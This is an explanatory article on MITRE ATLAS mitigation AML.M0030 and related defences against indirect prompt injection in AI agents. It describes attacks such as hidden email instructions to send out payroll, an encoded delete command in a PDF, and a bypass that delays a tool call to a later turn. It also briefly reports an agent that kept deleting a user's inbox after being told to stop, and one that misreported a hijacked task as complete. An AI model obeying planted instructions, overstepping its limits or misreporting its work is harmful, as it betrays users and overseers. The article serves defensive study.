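# Restricting an AI agent's tool calls after it reads untrusted content

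## The attack and the MITRE ATLAS recommendation

Restricting an AI agent's tool calls after it reads untrusted content is a defence against indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, recommends the measure in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, under the entry AML.M0030, "Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data". MITRE's main advice is that once text from an outsider has reached the model, the software around the model should stop carrying out its tool calls automatically.

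### How an agent comes to follow an outsider's instructions

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. At each turn, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool, and the results of earlier steps. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as "send email" with a recipient and an attachment. The model cannot run the function itself, so the software runs it, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again until it produces an answer.

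Suppose a user asks an office assistant of this kind to read a supplier's email and send a purchase order to the address it gives. The assistant has tools for reading mail, opening files and sending mail. Below the supplier's address, in white type on a white background, an attacker has added a sentence telling the assistant to forward the company's private payroll records to a different address. The model first calls the tool for reading mail, and the software copies the whole message into the context, including the hidden sentence. The context now contains requests from both the user and the attacker, all in ordinary English, and the model's next tool call may carry out either one.

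Nothing in how a language model works keeps trusted instructions separate from untrusted data. Developers mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to give the marks weight. But the marks are part of the same stream of text, and the software cannot guarantee that the model will respect them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up to work on safety, attributes prompt injection to this missing separation. Database programmers largely solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name as a command, but a language model has no separate channel for data.

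Telling the model to disregard the supplier's email would not help the user either, because the address for the purchase order has to come from it. The assistant must use that address and ignore the attacker's instructions, which appear in the same few lines.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Earlier work had mostly assumed that a user would type the hostile text into a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead plant the text where an application would fetch it, and they compared processing such text to executing arbitrary code. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, with tools to search, fetch web addresses, read and send email, read an address book and store notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused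 the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the same injection, so that it spread like a computer worm. In another, the model fetched new instructions from a mock attacker's server each time the user made a request.

The same researchers also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat, a publicly available product that could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They hid instructions in the comments of a web page on their own machine, where a reader would not see them. Over several exchanges, Bing Chat then tried to get the user to reveal their real name and follow a link containing it. Prompts that the chat filter blocked when a user typed them got through when they were in a web page.

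These were demonstrations, and Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often a typical attempt would succeed. The mock tools returned prepared content and touched no real systems. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, worked in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The models are long out of date, but the route Greshake and colleagues described, from a document to the model and from the model to a tool, still exists.

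### Why training and filtering do not settle the matter

Developers can train the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, or filter that material before the model receives it. Both defenses are attractive because they leave the agent free to act. MITRE ATLAS (2026) lists them as "Generative AI Model Alignment" and "Generative AI Guardrails", and advises developers to use them together and to keep testing the guardrails as attacks change.

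A case in the same catalogue supports this caution. In October 2024 the security company HiddenLayer put an injection into a PDF file and had Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a computer, work with the file. The injected text described the machine as a virtual environment for safely testing dangerous commands. It gave the command in encoded form, so a filter looking for the usual dangerous phrases, such as those for deleting files, would have found none. The agent ran the command, which decoded to an instruction to erase the whole file system.

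*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 Google DeepMind report, found that defences which did well against a fixed set of attacks did much worse once the attacker adjusted the wording to the defence. Further training on such attacks made Gemini more resistant but not immune, and the company recommended several layers of protection.

Even a very low failure rate can be too high when the attacker chooses how often to try. If a model resists 999 injections in 1,000, someone who sends a hostile email to 10,000 assistants that use it can expect about ten successes. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts on a single assistant has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Real attempts are not independent. The same text may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance than this calculation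 gives. Missing one message in a thousand is acceptable for a spam filter, but not for an assistant that could give away the payroll when it fails.

### What AML.M0030 recommends

The MITRE ATLAS entry begins with the danger that prompt injections in untrusted data can invoke an agent's tools and so violate confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three standard goals of computer security. Forwarding the payroll would breach confidentiality, changing the supplier's bank details in the company's records would damage integrity, and deleting the records would remove availability.

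The main recommendation is that tool invocation be "restricted or limited when untrusted data enters the LLM's context". The arrival of untrusted text triggers the restriction, so nobody has to decide whether the text is hostile or build a perfect detector. An honest supplier's email therefore triggers it just as an attacker's does. Once either email arrives, the context is "tainted", the term security engineers use for anything that untrusted input has touched.

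According to MITRE ATLAS, how far to restrict an agent's tool calls "may depend on the potential consequences of the action". An operator could therefore let an agent that has read untrusted content look up a public exchange rate but stop it from sending email outside the company. The entry doesn't include a scale for rating consequences, so the operator has to create one.

ATLAS suggests either blocking the automatic invocation of tools or requiring user confirmation, in which the software holds a tool call until a person approves it. In the supplier example, a block on sending mail stops the payroll from being sent, but it also stops the purchase order. Confirmation can let the purchase order go out and still stop the payroll, provided the user notices that nobody asked for the second message.

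The last sentence advises operators to consider "always requiring user confirmation" for high-consequence actions. "Always" could mean every time such an action follows untrusted content, with no exceptions for convenience. It could also cover every high-consequence action, whatever the agent has read, in which case the advice overlaps with a separate entry, AML.M0029, which calls for human approval of agent actions in general. The second reading is safer because it still protects the user when the software fails to recognise some text as untrusted.

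All of this is advice. The verbs are "recommended" and "consider", and ATLAS has no power to enforce anything.

MITRE created the entry, AML.M0030, on 29 October 2025 and last changed it on 23 December 2025. The July 2026 release still has that text, although MITRE revised several neighbouring entries on 31 July. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 26 mitigations in version 5.0.0, and *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, gives 32 for version 5.1.0 of November 2025. MITRE created six entries, AML.M0026 to AML.M0031, on 29 October, which accounts for the difference, so AML.M0030 almost certainly first appeared in version 5.1.0.

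It is less clear who proposed the recommendation, because its entry credits nobody. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on the catalogue's first 14 agent-focused techniques and subtechniques. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, for contributing to a project that helped develop more than ten mitigations.

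### A limit on damage

ATLAS links each mitigation to the attack techniques it counters, and it links AML.M0030 to three. AML.T0053 is the abuse of an agent's tools, which may include tools the user could not reach directly, according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS material. AML.T0086 is exfiltration, the theft of data through a tool call, as with the payroll email. AML.T0101 is the destruction of data through a tool call, as in the HiddenLayer case.

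MITRE ATLAS lists prompt injection separately, as AML.T0051, and does not link AML.M0030 to it. It does link other mitigations, including validating the inputs and outputs of an agent's components, and red teaming, in which a group attacks the system with permission. MITRE gives no reason for the omission, but it is consistent with how the restriction works. The hostile email still reaches the model, which may still follow it and propose to forward the payroll. The restriction applies after that, when the software would otherwise send the message. Human approval, AML.M0029, has the same three links as AML.M0030 and is not linked to prompt injection either.

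An operator who adopts the rule therefore assumes that the model will sometimes follow the wrong instruction, which is sounder than assuming it never will, and limits what can happen when it does. The rule does not stop an injection that needs no tool call. For example, the assistant could tell the user that the supplier has changed its bank account, and the user could then pay the attacker. Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to produce false summaries and links to scam pages, and a restriction on tools would not have prevented either.

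The rule also does not deal with a tool that is itself malicious, which the PromptRiskDB text of AML.T0086 expressly includes. In September 2025, someone who had published a popular email connector for agents under the name of the delivery service Postmark issued a new version that secretly copied every outgoing message to their own address. A check for untrusted content would have found nothing to act on, because the agents had read nothing hostile and proposed only the emails their users wanted.

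### What the entry leaves undefined

ATLAS does not define untrusted data. A web page from an unknown site clearly qualifies, but even an email from a supplier of ten years could be untrusted if someone has taken over the supplier's account. A cautious definition covers any text that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written or altered, which includes most of an ordinary inbox. It can also cover tool descriptions. Invariant Labs, a security research company, showed that an attacker can put instructions into the description of a remote tool, which the software loads into the context before the agent reads any documents. MITRE ATLAS includes that attack in its case studies, but AML.M0030 does not mention tool descriptions.

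The entry also gives no duration for the restriction, and there is evidence that a short one fails. Google's Gemini once blocked the use of tools with access to sensitive user information during the conversation turn in which untrusted data entered the context. According to PromptRiskDB, the security blog Embrace the Red bypassed this control in February 2024 with an injection that delayed the tool call until the next turn. By then the block had lifted, but the hostile text was still in the context. A restriction should last at least as long as the untrusted text remains in the context.

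Ending the conversation may not be enough either. In one demonstration by Greshake and colleagues, the model saved part of an injection to its stored notes. After the researchers reset the agent, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes from the last conversation, and then the injection took effect again. An operator who clears the restriction with each new session has to treat stored notes as untrusted too, or an injection saved in one session can take effect in a later one when the restriction is no longer in place.

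A third gap concerns which tools the rule covers. Exempting tools that only read, because they change nothing, would still let an attacker steal data. A request for a web address sends that address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can have the model put private data in the address. Greshake and colleagues described this use of searches and page requests in 2023. In the supplier example, an operator who blocked outgoing mail but left web browsing open would have blocked only one of the two ways to send data out.

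The omission in AML.M0030 with the largest practical consequences is that, unlike the entry on input and output validation, AML.M0033, it does not say the check should take place outside the agent. Another entry, AML.M0021, suggests writing much the same rule into the model's own instructions, so that the model requests human approval for risky actions when untrusted content is in the context. MITRE ATLAS adds that such guidelines work best together with guardrails. On its own, an instruction like this can fail because the attacker's text is in the same context, and the model may follow that text instead. Code outside the model avoids this weakness because it controls whether a call runs, whatever the model proposes.

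## Marking untrusted content and blocking tool calls

To apply MITRE's rule, code outside the model has to track whether the context contains untrusted content. Security engineers have long solved similar problems with taint tracking, in which software labels data when it arrives and copies the label to anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft adapted the technique for AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

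### How a label spreads

A simple design labels every message in the context. The operator's instructions and the user's request normally start as trusted. The result of a tool call takes the label of whatever the tool read, so an email from outside the company is labeled untrusted. The software then labels the whole context with the join of these labels, which means that one untrusted message makes the whole context untrusted.

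The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. If the only labels are trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and U is the more restrictive, then T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U. A single untrusted email therefore makes the whole context untrusted, however many trusted messages surround it.

When the model proposes a tool call, the call and its arguments inherit the context's label. This is deliberately cautious. Nobody can reliably tell which messages led the model to a particular call, so the software assumes that all of them did. The gate then takes only a few lines:

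```
join(a, b):
    return TRUSTED if a and b are both TRUSTED, else UNTRUSTED

context_label = TRUSTED      # operator's instructions, user's request

for each tool call the model proposes:
    if context_label == UNTRUSTED and call.tool in GATED_TOOLS:
        add "call refused" to the context
    else:
        result = run(call)
        context_label = join(context_label, result.label)
        put context_label on anything the call stored
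        add result to the context
```

In the supplier example, suppose the only gated tool is the one that sends mail. The assistant can read the supplier's email, but the email's label then makes the context untrusted. If the model follows the hidden sentence, it can still open the payroll file, but the gate blocks its call to send the file to the attacker. The gate checks only which tool is called and whether the context is untrusted, so it also blocks the call to send the purchase order to the supplier.

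The order of events also matters. If the user had typed in the supplier's address, the assistant could have sent the purchase order before reading the mail. An agent that reads more than it needs can also cause its own later tool calls to be blocked. In one task that Costa and colleagues ran, the user had already named the Slack channel, but the model fetched a list of channels anyway, and that untrusted list tainted the context.

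### Labels that name permitted readers

A label can also record who may read a piece of data, which lets a gate allow some calls from a tainted context. The join of two such labels is the overlap between their lists of readers. If Ann, Ben and Cat may read one file, and Ben, Cat and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cat may read a text that draws on both.

Suppose the supplier's email and the purchase order both list the user and the supplier as readers, while the payroll file lists the user and the payroll staff. A gate that checks recipients against these lists would let the purchase order go to the supplier and keep the payroll file from the attacker. But if the hidden sentence has already led the model to open the payroll file, only the user is listed as a reader of everything the model has read, so the gate refuses to send the purchase order too.

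Checking who may read data limits where the data can go, but an attacker can still choose the action. A hijacked assistant could, for example, send the supplier an order for the wrong goods. Costa and colleagues therefore allowed actions such as making payments, deleting files and changing passwords only in a trusted context. They allowed an email to be sent from a tainted context only if every recipient could already read its contents and the email had no untrusted link.

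They tested these policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with GPT-4o as the model. Without the gate, 152 injections succeeded, and with it, none broke the policy. Even when nobody was attacking, the gate reduced task completion from 75 to 37 per cent in the office environment, from 98.8 to 37.5 per cent in banking, and from 93.3 to 20 per cent in Slack. Completion hardly changed in travel (70 per cent without the gate and 73 per cent with it), where many tasks need only tools that the policy allows in a tainted context.

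### What to label, which tools to gate and for how long

An operator has to decide in advance which sources are untrusted. Costa and colleagues wrap each tool in a small piece of code that labels the tool's results, either as a whole or field by field. An email's body might be untrusted while its sender's address is trusted, because mail servers can authenticate addresses. In the simple design, labeling by field helps only if the software keeps the untrusted fields out of the context, because a single untrusted field taints the whole context.

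Costa and colleagues assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy, which is risky when a description comes from someone else's server. Microsoft (2026) warns that changing a description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing the operator's instructions. Labelling every outside description as untrusted would taint the context before the user typed anything, and the gate would block every tool on its list. A more workable approach is for the operator to review each description, keep a fixed copy, and refuse any new version until someone has checked it.

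Costa and colleagues also mention, with a warning, the option of relabeling a document as trusted once a prompt-injection detector has passed it. This would reduce the number of blocked tool calls, but the gate would be only as reliable as the detector.

The gated tools should include some that don't change anything. Costa and colleagues also required a trusted context for looking up the user's personal details and for downloading files. Web requests should be gated too, since an attacker could use one to send out the payroll figures.

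The label has to last into later turns, because Gemini's one-turn restriction was evaded (MITRE case study AML.CS0038). It should stay as long as the context contains the untrusted text or anything the model wrote after reading it.

When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace the older messages with a summary that the model writes. The summary should inherit the label of the context it came from, because an injected instruction can remain in the summary after the original email is gone.

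The same applies to memory. In a demonstration that MITRE lists as AML.CS0040, text in a shared Google document planted false facts in ChatGPT's memory, where they persisted in later chats. In another, AML.CS0051, a web page caused the personal assistant OpenClaw to add an attacker's instructions to its own future system prompts. Software that treats every system prompt as trusted would lose the label at that point. The design by Costa and colleagues can in principle prevent this by labelling whatever a tool writes, so that the label returns when the agent reads the data again. The operator still has to make sure that every store the agent can write to keeps the label, or block writes from a tainted context to any store that doesn't.

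### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also avoid the dangerous combination when designing the agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published two days after MITRE created its entry, lists three abilities:

- A: processing untrustworthy inputs;
- B: access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: changing state or communicating externally.

An agent should have no more than two of these in a session. If a task needs all three, the agent should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

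For an email assistant, the developer can give up any one of the three. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, which would keep most injections out. It could run without access to private data, which would leave an attacker little to steal. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after the user has checked the draft. MITRE's rule always uses the last approach, restricting actions once untrusted content has arrived. Meta's rule also permits an agent to read the open web and act freely, as long as it can't reach anything sensitive. Meta's example is a research assistant whose browser runs in isolation and has none of the user's logins.

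Meta's example of a travel assistant shows how to prevent data leaks through web browsing. The assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so the developer restricts its communication. It may visit addresses that a trusted source has returned, but not addresses it has composed itself, because an attacker could get it to include private data in them.

An agent can also change its combination of abilities during a session. For example, it might browse the internet, then give up outside communication before it opens internal systems. Meta specifies a one-way switch because the web pages are still in the context when the agent reads the internal data, which is also why a label on untrusted content has to last.

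The rule's weak point is the phrase "sensitive systems", which developers must interpret. An attacker could do serious damage through an assistant that reads outside mail and can delete a team's shared files, even if it has no access to private data. The rule prevents this only if the developer counts the shared files as a sensitive system. Meta says that following the rule is not enough by itself, and that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers.

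### Attempts to block fewer legitimate calls

The simple gate blocks so many calls because it is designed as if every message influenced every call. Siddiqui and colleagues tried instead to estimate which messages influenced the model's response. According to Costa and colleagues, the software looks for a subset of the messages that accounts for the response, then has the model write the response again from that subset alone. The new response needs only the labels of the messages in the subset, and Costa and colleagues say it is about as useful as the original.

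Writing the response again is important for security because a message that the estimate wrongly leaves out can't put instructions into the new answer, though the answer may be worse without it. An attacker's text might still affect which messages the software keeps. The method would still block the purchase order, because the address does come from the untrusted email. It would help if the user then asked for an unrelated reminder to a colleague, which the simple gate would block needlessly.

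*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a system that traces the influence of untrusted content after the agent has finished. It searches the log of a run for untrusted content in the arguments of later tool calls, including content the model has paraphrased. If it finds none, it tests whether the call would still have happened without the untrusted content. It also follows data through memory into later sessions.

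The NeuroTaint evaluation used 400 scenarios built on 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted data influenced a sensitive tool call in half of them and not in the others. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 cases of influence and raised 16 false alarms. A comparison system based on FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built by extending their simple design, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. In more than half of the harmless cases, the comparison system treated a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence, which supports the complaint about overblocking.

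The missed cases are less relevant to the simple gate. In one of them, a poisoned search result led the agent to send its research to an attacker's server. The simple gate would have marked that call untrusted because it came after the search result, whether or not anyone could prove that the result influenced it. Cai and colleagues also designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark, the two systems scored almost the same. NeuroTaint examines a run only after the tools have acted, so an operator could use it to investigate the payroll email but not to stop it.

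*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose et al., 2026) limits the tools available at each step instead of tracking labels. Before deployment, the system sorts the agent's tools into low-risk and high-risk. If the model proposes only low-risk calls, they can run. If it proposes only high-risk calls, the system makes just those tools available, and a second language model decides whether each call fits the task. If the model proposes both kinds, the high-risk calls wait for a later step.

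Betser and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases with injections. It had a lower attack success rate than the benchmark's own defences and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, with or without an attack. It took about 1.85 times as long to run and cost about twice as much. They also reported better task completion than four recent defences, but took those results from earlier papers rather than rerunning the defences under the same conditions.

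This approach could let the purchase order through while stopping the payroll email, which the simple gate cannot do. But the decision depends on a language model again, which gives up the simple gate's main strength. The second model sees a progress summary based partly on earlier tool results, so an attacker's text may be able to influence it. By default, the system treats read-only tools as low-risk and the second model does not check them, so a web request that carries data out can still get through.

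### How a test can flatter a gate

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) examined an existing benchmark for gates on tool calls and found its results badly wrong. The benchmark's software never delivered 39 of the 43 attack texts to the agent. It counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent was using it for the user's own task. It also attributed task failures to the gates when they had other causes, such as a missing file, and it didn't keep the records of individual runs that would have revealed these errors.

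Shaw scored 258 recorded attack runs and found that 21.7 per cent of the attacks succeeded when judged by the name of the tool, but 1.2 per cent when judged by what the agent did with the tool. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a reported attack success rate of 62.8 per cent. In the corrected test, it followed none of the 43 attacks, although it read the injected text in 41 of them.

Scoring attacks by the name of the tool called exaggerates the danger and can make a gate look better than it is. Suppose an agent with no gate makes a legitimate database query in 20 runs out of 100, and the benchmark counts each one as a successful attack. A gate that refuses every database query would then appear to stop 20 attacks, although it blocked only legitimate queries. Testing with a model that cannot use tools can also make a gate look better than it is. One of Shaw's four models failed all ten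 tasks in a simple test of tool use, so attacks on it would have failed with or without a gate.

Shaw then used the corrected test to compare three gates on a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, with 43 attacks and 52 ordinary tasks. One gate applied fixed checks to the arguments of each call, another offered only the tools that the user's request seemed to need, and the last used a second language model to judge each call. Without a gate, one attack succeeded, and the agent told the user only that the task was complete. Only the gate that limited the choice of tools stopped this attack. The agent failed to complete six of the ordinary tasks with the judging model, compared with four without a gate. These differences are far too small to show which gate is best.

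None of Shaw's gates used labels, so the results do not measure MITRE's rule directly. The AgentDojo test did use a labelling gate, but under favourable conditions. AgentDojo's data is not marked as trusted or untrusted, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. The gate could therefore never miss the source of an attack, whereas a real operator has to guess which fields an attacker will choose.

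The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how success is defined. AgentDojo scored about 20 attacks on the gated agent as successful, but Costa and colleagues ruled them all out after checking by hand. They were clearly right in some cases, because the gate had refused the call and the benchmark had counted it anyway. In others, the agent had done what the attacker wanted, such as adding an event to the user's calendar, but the policy allowed it.

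Shaw used fixed attacks, as did Costa and colleagues. An attacker who knew the defence could improve those attacks. Against a judging model, the attacker would look for more persuasive wording. Wording doesn't affect a gate that checks only labels, so there the attacker would look for a source the operator forgot to label or a tool missing from the list.

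## Asking the user before a tool call runs

User confirmation is the milder form of MITRE's rule. The gate holds a tool call from a tainted context until the user approves it. Work such as sending the purchase order can then continue, whereas a block would end it.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, estimated how many more tasks an agent can finish when a user can approve held calls. They ran GPT-5 on the AgentDojo tasks with a simple gate based on labels. The agent finished 43.4 per cent of the tasks without any approval, and 72.3 per cent when a user could approve the calls that the gate held. No real users took part. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every held call in a task that the agent went on to finish, so the higher figure depends on the user being attentive and patient.

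With labels, the agent also interrupts the user less often than if it asked before every consequential action. With the smaller o3-mini model, approvals across all finished tasks fell from about 48 to 32, and the agent completed just as many tasks.

The user can also vouch for a text once, before the model reads it, instead of approving each resulting call separately. Kolluri and colleagues call this endorsement. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. Endorsement is risky when the text contains something the user cannot see. A user who endorsed the supplier's email as it appears on screen would also endorse the sentence in white type, so the software should display the plain text that the model will receive.

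### What the user needs to see

If the prompt only asks "Allow the assistant to send an email?", the user can't tell the purchase order from the payroll email. The prompt has to show the recipient's full address, the text and the attachments. The gate should copy these from the call itself, because a model that has followed the attacker's sentence may describe the payroll email as a routine confirmation. The gate must then run exactly the call the user approved, so that the model can't change the recipient afterwards.

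Many products show less than this. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. ChatGPT's Actions and the general-purpose agent Manus asked for permission with almost no detail. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed the raw command, which a programmer may be able to judge but most other people can't.

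Even seeing the exact command may not help the user judge what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports the study examined. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

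*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a user may need information from outside an action to judge it. An email with an attachment called "summary" looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent has just copied the payroll into that file. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that prompts show the data's labels and origin, since an attacker cannot alter the labels. If the prompt for the purchase order showed that the address came from an outside email, a careful user could compare it with the supplier's usual address.

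### Why the gate should ask, and not the model

MITRE's AML.M0029 covers human approval of agent actions in general. It allows the approver to be the user, a technical employee or a specialist from the business. Software such as an auditing agent may help, but a person should make the final decision.

MITRE suggests matching the level of approval to the consequences, because approvals take time. Minor, repetitive tasks may need very little oversight, while an agent in a system with significant consequences may need approval from several people in different organisations. Microsoft similarly advises human approval for access to financial data, sharing outside the company and changes to accounts.

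In AML.M0021 (revised 31 July 2026), MITRE instead suggests instructing the model to ask the user before unsafe, privileged, irreversible or externally visible actions when untrusted content is in the context. This depends on the model recognizing such content and choosing to ask, and an attacker can claim in an email that the user has already approved the action.

The instruction to ask first can fail even without an attacker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. The instruction is still worth including because it may lead the model to request confirmation for a risky action that the operator left off the gate's list.

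The software around the model shows the confirmation prompt, so it appears whether or not an attacker has manipulated the model. In a demonstration that MITRE lists as AML.CS0045, a web page contained instructions for the agent in the code editor Cursor to run a command that would send out files containing the user's credentials. Cursor asked the user before running the command, so the user had a chance to stop it.

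The setting that turns on user approval also needs protection. In AML.CS0050, the security company DepthFirst showed that a malicious link could steal a login token for OpenClaw. With the token, an attacker could turn off user approval and then run commands on the user's machine.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

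The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. But its usage data is consistent with the result. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most of those commands are probably safe. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

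Yan studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the unrequested ones, although each prompt described the data, recipient or amount involved. Most (88 per cent) approved an unrequested call to the airport, and about a third let the assistant read their bank transactions. Nobody had hijacked the assistant, and some of the extra actions looked helpful, so approving them was not always a mistake.

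Another group in Yan's study first set general rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision until the assistant wanted to act. When it asked, they approved 66.8 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software should therefore not treat a run of approvals as permission to stop asking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests how a company can test its reviewers. The company can record how long they take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It can also insert wrong proposals, which the software blocks even if a reviewer approves them, and count how many the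 reviewers catch.

### Repeated requests

A human reviewer, like a model that resists most injections, will eventually fail if an attacker can keep trying. If a reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad requests and judges each one independently, the chance of missing at least one of 25 is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the chance of missing at least one of two is 98 per cent. Real judgements are not independent, since a strange request may put the reviewer on guard and a long series may wear the reviewer down.

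Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated this problem with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five of the tools read material such as email and web pages. The other seven performed actions such as sending mail, deleting files or changing the settings of industrial equipment. The simplest attackers planted a plain instruction, claimed false authority or disguised the text. An adaptive attacker tried up to 25 times, varying the details of the call. In the worst case, the attacker had full control of the model, which then tried every attack available, including flooding the reviewer with requests.

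Aljumaily and colleagues compared four gates outside the model with three other methods: warnings in the prompt, marks around outside text, and a detector model. The weakest gate checked only whether the task allowed the tool. Two others also checked the arguments of each call, one more thoroughly than the other. The strictest, a task-bound gate, allowed only the calls that the user's task required and stopped confidential data from leaving.

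Human approval was tested alone and behind three of the gates. The reviewer saw every call with a severity of at least 8 out of 10, or at least 3 once the context was tainted. Writing a file was rated 3, sending an email 5, and sending out confidential data 10.

A formula stood in for the reviewer, with a catch rate that started at 90 per cent and fell as the number of requests grew. At 0.6 approval requests per legitimate task, the rate fell to about 74 per cent before the attacker had made any requests, and to about 36 per cent after ten hostile requests.

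The table gives attack success rates for a single disguised injection, a campaign by the adaptive attacker and a fully compromised model. Harm is the average severity of the worst action carried out in each of the compromised model's runs.

| Defence | Single attack | Up to 25 attempts | Compromised model | Mean harm (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Marked text and detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
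| Approval and taint, no other gate | 18% | 64% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of allowed tools | 53% | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Thorough argument checks | 15% | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound gate | 4% | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Task-bound gate, approval and taint | 1% | 3% | 9% | 0.26 |

With approval as the only barrier, the compromised model kept sending approval requests until the reviewer made a mistake. Behind the task-bound gate, approval reduced mean harm from 0.69 to 0.26 and required 0.57 approval requests per legitimate task. Asking only about the most severe actions made no difference, because the gate had already blocked those. All of the improvement came from the taint trigger, which also showed the reviewer minor actions that the task permitted once the context was tainted, such as writing a report that the attacker had falsified.

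All the approval and taint results come from simulations with no human reviewers. The task-bound gate's figures are low partly because the gate allowed exactly the actions that the scoring counted as authorised.

Aljumaily and colleagues separately ran the 13 tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, but without approval or taint tracking. They tested each defence against 156 attacks per model. With no defence, 66 per cent of attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 86 per cent against the larger. With the task-bound gate, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64 per cent of cases and the larger in 84 per cent, but only 1.3 and 7.7 per cent of attacks succeeded. All of these successes were in one task, where the attacker falsified a report that the agent had permission to write. Both models are small, and the attacks did not adapt to the defences.

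### A cap on approval requests

Aljumaily and colleagues propose limiting how many requests can reach the reviewer in one run of the agent. Once the limit is reached, the gate refuses any further calls that need approval. This helps because a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of bad requests has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one if there are two, but a 93 per cent chance if there are 25.

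In the simulation where approval was the only gate, a compromised model carried out a severe action in every run with no cap, in 37.4 per cent of runs with a cap of two, and in 17.3 per cent with a cap of one. Mean harm fell from 10 with no cap to 4.40 with a cap of two and 2.25 with a cap of one. The cap of one also reduced completion of legitimate tasks from 99.5 to 95.4 per cent. When approval came after the task-bound gate, a cap of one reduced mean harm from 0.24 to 0.04 in this set of runs and lowered completion by about half a percentage point.

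An attacker can use a cap to obstruct the user. If hostile requests use up the allowance, the gate will also block the purchase order. The count resets with each run, so the cap is less effective against an attacker who spreads attempts over many emails. With approval as the only barrier, a cap of two reduced the adaptive attacker's mean harm only from 4.42 to 3.43.

### When current products ask

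Fifteen of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues surveyed asked for approval while the agent was working. Google's Gemini CLI asked before every action in its restricted mode. OpenAI's Codex let commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and asked when a command needed to go outside it. Cursor asked when it rated an action as high-risk. None of the 21 let users label data as trusted or untrusted, and the survey does not list receiving untrusted content as a trigger for an approval request.

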